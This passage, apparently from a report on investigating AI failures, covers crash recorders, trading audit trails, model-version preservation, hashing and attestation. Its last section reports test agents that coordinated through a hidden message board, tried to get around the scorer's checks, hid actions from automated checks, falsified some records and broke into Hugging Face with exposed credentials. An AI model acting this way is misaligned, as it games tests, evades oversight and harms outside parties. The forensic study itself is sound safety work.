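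The logged speeds also show roughly when it became too late to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at 19.9 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the braking could build up at no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car would have needed 42 metres to stop, including 26 metres while the braking built up. The software could have stopped the car short of her if it had recognised at 2.6 seconds that she was crossing. At 1.2 seconds, the car had about 22 metres left, which was too short a distance to stop in.

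The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The agency also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, citing evidence from company policies and staffing. A good software log helped investigators narrow the technical question, but it was not enough to settle how much of the blame belonged to the software, the operator or the company. It also left a small gap, because a communication delay meant investigators could not tell whether the car had begun to slow before the operator seized the wheel.

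Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. The company tested the revised version itself and told the NTSB that it would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### San Francisco: a complete video and an incomplete account

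Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, also had a good record of its worst crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to examine the data, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over.

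According to a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise staff planned to play the full video in those meetings rather than describe what it showed. Poor internet connections interfered with playback in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen the video only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

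A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Cruise's first two written reports also left out the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

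Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Either way, the regulators would have been better off with a copy of the file. When a company has to report an incident, it writes the account itself, and a video call leaves the regulator with no record to check that account against.

### Key Largo: the file that was still there

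On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of video and other data to Tesla's servers and then deleted its local copy. Police and the plaintiffs' lawyers sought the data, but Tesla said for years that it did not have the package. In 2024 a forensic specialist working for the plaintiffs copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and recovered the deleted copy, along with traces of its upload. Deleting a file often removes only the entry that points to it, so the contents can survive until something overwrites them. Tesla then found its own copy.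 Its lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied that it meant to hide evidence.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found on 1 August 2025 that the driver was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and a further $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered file influenced the verdict.

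The case depended on a record that the crash recorder rules did not cover. The US requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for downloading crash recorder data is commercially available, and under federal law the car's owner owns those data. Neither rule gave the families a copy of the package on Tesla's servers. They recovered it because the computer still existed and one specialist knew where to look.

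### Trading: orders, clocks and algorithms

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. Regulators had plenty of records but no easy way to combine them, so staff had to piece together data from many separate markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their joint account on 30 September, almost five months later. They traced the start of the fall to an automated program that sold 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to trading volume and without regard to price.

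That account was incomplete. In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with spoofing, or placing large orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. A record of completed trades would not contain such orders. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

In 2012 the SEC ordered the markets to build a Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that follows every order in US shares and options from creation to execution or cancellation, including any changes and routing. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. They must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds. EU rules set a limit of 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders and one millisecond for most other algorithmic trading.

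Those tolerances determine when an investigator can tell which of two events came first. If each of two clocks may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the order of events they record is certain only when the timestamps differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. For two US brokers, $2\varepsilon$ is a tenth of a second, long enough for a fast trading program to send and cancel many orders.

Audit trails show what an algorithm did, but regulators need other powers to find out how it works. EU authorities can ask a firm at any time for details of its trading algorithms, limits and tests. Firms must label orders with the algorithm responsible and record when each material change to their software was made, who made and approved it, and what it altered. In 2015 the US futures regulator proposed letting its staff inspect trading source code without a subpoena. Firms feared leaks of their most valuable secrets,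 and the regulator withdrew the plan in 2020.

### What carries over to language models and agents

The clock rule for financial trading is the easiest to copy for AI. It allows US brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds. A model call usually takes seconds, so the same limit would let an investigator put most steps in order across a provider, a deployer and a tool's operator. Ordinary servers can stay within it using free software.

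A fixed format for logs would also help, provided it applies to the facts recorded about the text and not to the text itself. The EU's record of changes to trading software is a good model because it shows what changed and when, which is what outsiders most often fail to establish in AI cases. The AI Act's logging articles don't require anything this specific for most high-risk systems.

Independent custody of records is especially important. Uber, Cruise and Tesla each controlled the best evidence about their own conduct. Uber handed over its data, Cruise showed a video, and Tesla held a file it said it did not have. US share trading avoids part of this problem because each broker sends its records to a central database by the next morning, usually before anyone has asked about them. AI companies could similarly deposit sealed copies of their records with a third party, perhaps only for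 agents that can move money or delete data. Cryptographic methods that detect later changes to a record would make these deposits more useful.

The trigger used in crash recorders would work poorly for AI agents. A car recorder can discard almost everything because a crash produces a sudden change of speed, which triggers it to save the data around that moment. An agent's harmful action can look like any other tool call, and the cause may be a document it read weeks earlier. A buffer that saved the last few minutes whenever an agent deleted many records would have recorded the Replit incident, but not the first bad recommendations in the financial adviser example, because nothing would have triggered it. A crash recorder would have missed the collision that killed Elaine Herzberg for much the same reason.

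The contents also differ. NHTSA can specify speed and steering in advance because every car has them, whereas a language model's input can be any text. The long agent run estimated earlier takes about a megabyte even when the log stores each piece of text only once, which is nearly 800 times the size of the addition that car makers spent years resisting. The UN protects privacy in car records by leaving out names, places and sound. A regulator cannot do the same for conversations, because the private material may be the input that caused the failure.

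The other obstacle is that a company that rents a language model never has the computer it runs on. After a crash, the owner or the police keep the car with its computer inside, which is how the Tesla file came to light. If an AI provider deletes its copy of the log, the customer has no machine from which a specialist could recover it.

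## Preserving the model version, its settings and the integrity of the records

The model name in a customer's records does not identify the version or settings that ran. Providers replace the weights, edit the system prompt and send requests to different servers without changing the product's name. The GPT-4o and Grok failures of 2025 both came from changes of this kind.

### One name, several systems

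OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering people and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night it patched the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, "GPT-4o" had referred to at least three combinations of weights and system prompt: the old version, the new version, and the new version with a patched prompt.

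OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To check that explanation, an outsider would need the model from before and after the update, and ideally test versions that each contained only one of the changes. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes contained too little detail.

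xAI attributed Grok's fixation on South African racial politics in May 2025 to a change someone made to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's account. Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025) attributes the change to an employee, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process. A perfect copy of Grok's weights would not have reproduced the failure without that prompt.

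xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, which should have given outsiders a reliable history. Two months later Grok began posting antisemitic material. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced this to a code update on 7 July that brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that a sentence xAI blamed was missing from the published history. xAI updated that history by hand, so it recorded what someone had remembered to publish. A change log is useful for finding candidate causes, but it is weak evidence of what ran.

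Routing can also change the system without anyone editing the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. It also reports that the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Together AI announced the switch in its changelog, but software that called the old name would have kept running without an error.

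According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Anthropic documents its pinned identifiers as frozen snapshots, whereas OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna names refer to capability tiers whose underlying model version can change. A deployer that logs a pinned identifier therefore has better evidence of which version it used than one that logs a tier. Even a pinned identifier does not cover the deployer's own prompt and documents, and it may not cover the provider's serving software.

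### What to freeze

The table lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct the system, starting with the model and working outwards.

| Part | What to save | How it can change under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every file of the version in service, including any add-on files from fine-tuning | The provider ships an update |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Its vocabulary and rules | A new release maps the same numbers to different text |
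| Serving software and numerical precision | Program versions, chip type and number format | The provider moves to a less precise format to save money |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limits and random seed | A default value changes |
| System prompt | The full text as sent, with any inserted dates or user details | An employee edits it |
| Scaffold code | The exact revision and its software libraries | An update reintroduces old instructions |
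| Filters | Their own models, rules and thresholds | Someone adjusts a threshold |
| Retrieval store | A dated copy of the documents and the search index | Someone adds, corrects or deletes a document |
| Tool state | Database contents, permissions and tool versions | The agent's own actions alter it |

The parts near the bottom usually change fastest, so an investigator should generally copy them first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a snapshot of a retrieval store captures its contents at only one moment, while the contents keep changing. If the advisory firm in their example copies its documents after the unauthorised transaction, it has them as they stood on the day of the copy. To recover the documents that the assistant used weeks earlier, the firm needs dated versions or a record of every edit. Even with all nine parts preserved, two runs can differ because of small numerical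 effects in the hardware.

The weights are the largest single item for most systems, but they are cheap to store. For a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each,

$$10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ terabytes}.$$

At the storage price used earlier for logs, $0.023 per gigabyte per month, one copy costs $46 a month, or about $5,500 over ten years. A provider that released a new version every week would accumulate 104 terabytes in a year and pay about $2,400 a month to keep them all, a negligible sum for a company that can train a trillion-parameter model.

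Security is a better reason for caution, because a copy of the weights is valuable to thieves and every extra copy needs protection. Providers could reduce the risk by encrypting old versions and keeping them offline, although this would delay access when an investigator asks for one. They also need to store the serving software with the weights, because a two-terabyte file may be useless after ten years if nobody can rebuild the program that ran it.

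### What developers have promised to keep

Anthropic has made the most explicit public commitment. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models the company deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this was more than any other laboratory had done.

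Anthropic made the commitment because of users' attachment to particular models, research, the safety risks of models that resist replacement, and the models' possible welfare, rather than to support incident investigation. Its scope reflects those reasons. The company promises to keep the weights and a report that includes an interview with the model, but does not mention the serving software, filters or system prompts. It also does not promise outsiders access, and a preserved model can stay out of an investigator's reach, as one did in the 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

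A developer can store a model without keeping it available for use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still choose it and that others can request access through the API. The company makes no such promise for future models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

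OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available through its API for the time being (OpenAI, 2026). An investigator who uses the API may still not be testing the version that answered a particular user, because OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year.

Providers are also retiring models faster. AI Central reports that Anthropic guarantees 60 days' notice before it retires a model. A deployer that discovers a slow-building harm three months after a retirement notice may be unable to test the model without the provider's help. Deployers could ask for a contract clause requiring the provider to restore a retired version for an incident investigation.

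### Hashes, timestamps and custody

An investigator who receives a stored model or log needs to know that nobody altered it on the way. The basic tool for this is a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. At a gigabyte per second, hashing two terabytes of weights takes about 33 minutes.

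A digest is more useful if someone outside the company dates it. The company sends the digest to a time-stamping service, which adds the time and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The service never sees the file, so the company can date a confidential log without disclosing it. The timestamp shows that the file existed by that time, but not when it was created.

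For a log that grows, companies can use a hash chain, in which each digest depends on the new entry and on the digest before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, t_i, e_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $t_i$ the time and $e_i$ the entry. A toy version shows how this works. Leave out the times, let each entry be a number, start from $h_0 = 0$, and use the simple rule $h_i = (7h_{i-1} + e_i) \bmod 101$, the remainder after division by 101. The second pair of columns shows what happens if someone later edits the recommendation.

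| Event | Original entry | Digest | Edited entry | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant starts on model version 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Assistant recommends product 17 | 17 | 45 | 12 | 40 |
| Assistant transfers €60 | 60 | 72 | 60 | 37 |

The edit changes every later digest. If the firm deposited the final digest, 72, with a time-stamping service on Monday, an investigator who recalculates it as 37 on Friday knows that the log has changed. In this toy version, a forger could adjust the last entry to bring the total back to 72. A real hash function is designed so that finding such an adjustment would take impractically long.

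The outside deposit is essential because, without one, the firm could edit an entry, recalculate all the later digests and present a chain with no visible flaw. It could also cut off the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes every check. How often the firm makes deposits matters, because it can rewrite anything recorded since the last one.

Hashing does not show that the entries are true. If the assistant had been running on version 5 and the software wrote 4 by mistake, the digests would still be 4, 45 and 72, and the chain would pass every test. An event that nobody logged also leaves no gap in the chain. Hashing protects a record only from the moment of hashing, so if a company hashes its logs after learning of a failure, the hashes do not rule out earlier edits.

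Investigators combine digests with a chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. For example, an engineer at the provider copies the weights at 10:00 on Tuesday, writes down the digest and hands the drive to a courier, who signs for it. A laboratory receives the drive on Wednesday, recalculates the digest before doing anything else, and then works only on a second copy. If the digests match, the laboratory has the file that the engineer copied, but it still relies on the engineer's statement that this version was serving customers a month earlier.

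### Proof of which version ran

Version attestation is meant to close that gap by tying each output to the version of the model that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that adequate attestation would also cover the settings, the retrieved documents and the serving environment, and they list it among the tools that AI forensics lacks. They note that the AI Act points towards such a tool without defining it.

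One approach relies on hardware. Some processors and AI chips can run a program in a sealed area that the operator of the computer is not supposed to be able to alter, and can sign a statement about what is running there. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses such hardware as follows:

1. The server loads the weights into the sealed area and calculates their digest once, at startup.
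2. It records digests of the inputs before the model runs.
3. After the model answers, the hardware signs a record that links the digest of the weights to the inputs, the system prompt and the output.
4. The signature includes a fresh number chosen by the person checking it, so the operator cannot pass off an old record as a new one.

*KNOX* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. It signs a separate record for each model that plans the task, carries it out or judges the result, so that nobody can swap one of them unnoticed. It also records whether each tool call passed the checks that applied to it. For the financial adviser, the record of these checks would show which rule let the unauthorised transaction through.

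Both designs depend on the chip maker's security and on the sealed area running the right program, and both must be running before the failure. A digest identifies a set of weights but does not contain them, so if the provider deletes the weights, investigators can prove that a particular model ran but cannot test it.

A second approach relies on mathematics instead of trust in the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a fixed value that ties it to a particular configuration without revealing that configuration, and then supplies a proof that an answer came from it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) builds on the intermediate values that a model computes on the way to its output. If the provider claims a false output, some step in the computation must contradict another, and the checker tries to find the contradiction.

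Such proofs used to be too slow for commercial use. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed several minutes to prove one result from a 13-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone check a commercial model's answer on an ordinary processor, without learning the weights or the number of layers. Its commitment covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, most of what investigators of the two 2025 failures would have wanted. The guarantee allows for a small share of irregular computation and tokens, below public thresholds, because real hardware produces slightly different numbers from run to run. An investigator would have to consider whether a harmful answer could fall within that allowance.

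### Testing an endpoint from outside

No provider has to offer attestation, so researchers have developed statistical tests that compare the behaviour of two endpoints (the addresses at which a provider's software answers requests), or of one endpoint at two different times. Early tests were expensive because they compared many long answers, but newer ones examine only a single word.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the one-letter prompt "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Along with the first token of its answer, each endpoint returned the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates, which are the logarithms of the chances the model gave them. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test averages them. If $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ over 24 requests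 before a given moment and $\bar b_i$ the average over the 24 requests after it, the size of the change is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared. The researchers reported a change only if $S$ was above 1, meaning that a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely, and was also at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level.

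They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Almost all involved models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. They found no change on any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed, which suggests that some providers keep named versions stable.

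The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 7% chance of changing within 30 days of a failure and about a 35% chance within six months. The rate varied widely between providers, and nobody confirmed most of the suspected changes. Even so, the figures suggest that an investigator who starts months after a failure should not assume that the same model is still running.

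Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities, so they designed a test for changes to a model that needs only its text output. At temperature zero a model should always output its most likely token, but for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and repeated requests can return either one. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, so only one appears. If an unchanged model returns each token half the time, there is a one in four chance that three requests will all return the same one. With five such prompts, the chance of this happening on every prompt is about one in a thousand.

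In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, this test found eight lasting changes, including the switch that Together AI had announced. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year at typical prices, so a regulator could afford to monitor every major model on the market and would have a dated baseline when an incident occurred. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes using the same fixed set of prompts for every endpoint, which would keep such a baseline usable after a change.

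These tests show that something changed, but not what. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) treats the thing under test as a "served model instance", which combines the model, its version, its numerical precision and the settings of the service. A difference in the text could come from any of them. A test of plain answers also would not reveal a change in how the service executes tool calls.

An investigator with a trusted copy of the model can test whether an endpoint is serving that model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) generates many answers to a prompt on the trusted copy, then ranks the endpoint's answer among them by score. If the two models are the same, each rank should come up about equally often over many prompts. The test uses ordinary user prompts because a dishonest provider could recognise unusual ones and send them to the genuine model.

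*API-TAIL* (2026) goes further and scores each answer directly by how probable it is under the claimed model, using one answer per prompt. This suggests a way to look back in time. A provider that has kept two versions could calculate how probable each makes the text in an old log. If the logged tokens are on average 1% more probable under the old version than under the new one, then over 1,000 tokens the old version is favoured by

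$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The calculation works only if the log contains the complete input and the sampling settings, and if one of the two candidates was the version that ran. It would still help settle the many cases where a company knows when it released an update but not which servers had received it.

### Legal holds and Article 73(6)

These methods can help only if the company has stopped deleting evidence. In US federal courts, a party that can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must suspend routine deletion of relevant records. The modern form of this duty comes from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, in which the bank's staff deleted emails about their colleague Laura Zubulake's discrimination claim despite instructions to keep them. In 2004 the judge ruled that the jury could assume the missing emails would have hurt the bank, and in 2005 the jury awarded her $29 million.

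Since 2015 the federal rules have allowed that kind of penalty only when a party destroyed electronic records to deprive the other side of them. If the party was only careless, a court can order no more than is needed to repair the harm to the other side's case. An AI company that overwrites an old model as part of its normal release cycle, before it knows of any complaint, probably risks little.

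A hold after an AI failure should name the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the other parts in the table above, along with the dates in question. The 2025 order against OpenAI concerned output logs, which are not enough to run the model again. The hold should also go to the right company. A firm that faces a lawsuit over its chatbot must preserve its own prompts and documents, but its model supplier generally has no such duty until it expects to become a party itself or receives a subpoena.

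Article 73(6) of the AI Act requires a provider that has reported a serious incident involving a high-risk system to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the incident duties in Article 73 apply to the deployer.

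The paragraph requires the provider only to give notice, not to get permission or keep a copy of the old version. A provider could therefore inform the authority and overwrite the model the same day, unless the authority reacted quickly enough to stop it. The rule also doesn't bind the company most likely to change the model. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on a rented model, the duty falls on the bank, as the logging duties do. The model's supplier may know nothing of the incident and ship an update on schedule.

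### Repair and evidence

OpenAI's response to the flattering version of GPT-4o shows why companies should not be banned from making changes before an outside investigator arrives. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and the company had good reason to worry about those in a fragile state of mind. It patched the prompt within hours of deciding that the model was misbehaving. If it had waited for an investigator, more people would have received harmful advice.

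Preserving evidence conflicts less with repair for software than for a crashed car, because a company can copy software before repairing it. A system prompt takes up a few kilobytes, and the weights are already in storage, so the company only has to avoid deleting them. It could sensibly suspend deletion first, then copy the prompt, documents and tool state, record their digests, make the repair and log the time of the repair. For most failures, this would delay the repair by minutes.

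Repairing the damage from an AI failure can destroy evidence. Shutting down a runaway agent erases the context it was working from, unless the scaffold has saved it. Restoring a damaged database from a backup overwrites the state the agent left behind. A company that finds a malicious email in its customers' inboxes has to remove it quickly, and may have no right to keep a copy of each inbox. In these cases the company should stop the harm first and record exactly what it changed.

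The law can also require companies to delete models or data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, which may conflict with keeping an old retrieval store. An authority could resolve such conflicts by taking a sealed copy for the length of an investigation and destroying it afterwards.

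If nobody has kept the model, investigators may still be able to recover it from a running computer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention tools that reconstruct a failed model from what remains in a system. In 2024 researchers at Georgia Tech described one of them, AI Psychiatry, which located 30 models in copies of computer and graphics-chip memory and ran them again. Those models were small and performed tasks such as recognising images. A trillion-parameter model is spread across many chips in a provider's data centre, and loading a new version removes the old one from the chips' memory. The method is more promising for a drone, a car or a home assistant that runs its own model, provided the investigator reaches the device before anyone switches it off.

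## Reading very large logs: the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Most of the records survived, including the agents' chains of thought, but there was far more text than anyone could read. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small outside team each reconstructed the attack from different records, and they partly disagreed on why it happened.

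### The break-in

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks discovered that they could leave one another messages in a service that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service as a message board.

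The agents had a way to produce a valid flag for any task within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026). But they wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they spent days trying to get around that check. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, which peaked between 11 and 13 July.

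Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies traced the agents to OpenAI. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to an outside account where its agents had been storing files. The files included Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible, and California later sued the company over the attack.

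### Three people, seven questions

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and, unusually, their methods. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 and 15–16 August, making six days in all.

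OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh.

| Question | Answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Transcripts, plus OpenAI's account of what each model was for |
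| What were their instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the specified flaw | Transcripts |
| What happened, in what order? | Message board from 8 July, main attack from 11 July, most agents stopped on 12 July | Messages and reconstructed times |
| How did the agents reason? | Most wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and many recognised that the attack was out of bounds | Chains of thought |
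| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | AI searches of the transcripts |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on projects involving hundreds of agents | Messages traced to their writers and readers |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, mainly through its impossible tasks | Chains of thought and the test designers' own estimates |

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. An investigator would need most of this information to judge whether a similar attack could happen again.

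OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It withheld details of how it had trained the research model and how much text each agent could produce, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private draft. In return, the report opens with the investigators' own statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

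### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board that OpenAI made on 20 July. It held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments, because agents had to cut a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Reassembling the fragments left about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

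The other was a set of transcripts. On the first visit, the team started with about 80 and received about 200 more after asking for broader data. OpenAI had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This method favours the agents most visibly involved in the attack and can miss those that did the preparatory work.

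To find out how much was missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the selected transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

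For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to choose transcripts. It supplied every ExploitGym run by the two models in the relevant week whose text contained the message board's address, 1,196 in all. With the earlier set, the team had about 1,300. The team drew another 100 messages, and this time it traced 93 to the exact action that posted them. For six more it found the likely agent but not the action, and it could not trace the remaining message to any agent.

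Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample by itself supports a slightly weaker claim. If a share $p$ of all messages came from agents outside the set, the chance of finding at most one such message in 100 is

$$(1-p)^{100} + 100\,p\,(1-p)^{99}.$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 4.7%, so the share is probably above 95%, but the sample cannot show that it is much higher. The 93 exact matches instead indicate how much of those agents' activity the transcripts recorded. The investigators estimated this at a bit over 90%, and the usual margin of error for a sample of this size gives a range of 86% to 97%. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps where the system had reset an agent's environment to an earlier state.

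Neither estimate covers agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package service, but the investigators did not check this figure closely. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified. As far as the team could tell, agents did this only in small, obvious tests.

The investigators had almost no records from before 7 July. Agents had been leaving messages in the package service since May, but OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July after an outage, which cleared the messages. OpenAI states in its technical report that it preserved the old service's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

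### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the timestamps within the time and computing power available. Without them, the team could not have established which agent made a discovery first or how quickly others followed.

The solution was to look for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example because it asked the computer for the date or received a dated reply from a website. If an agent saw time $t_a$ at message $a$ of its transcript and time $t_b$ at message $b$, the estimated time of a message $k$ between them is

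$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at message 200 and 14:30 at message 260. Message 220 is a third of the way between them, so the method dates it to 14:10. The estimate could be badly off if one command in that stretch took 20 minutes to run, because the method treats every message as taking equally long.

The team tested the method by hiding about 139,000 of the known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually had another close by. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The team's times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen a clock, and to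 within a few minutes for the ten estimated with the formula.

OpenAI's technical report, which the investigators did not see before publication, can also be compared with their findings. It puts the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, the first disclosure of secret data by a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and the first command an agent ran there at 16:07 the same day. Wijk and colleagues give these times as about 09:40, 04:40 and 16:00. The agreement is encouraging, but the two accounts are not fully independent because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the companies' own timelines.

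All this work went into estimating a field that an ordinary log can store in a few bytes per action. A good estimate is enough to describe how an attack spread over several days, but not to settle which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart.

### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. OpenAI withheld the exact lengths, but if the average was two million, the set contained 2.6 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 70 years of full-time work to read it all.

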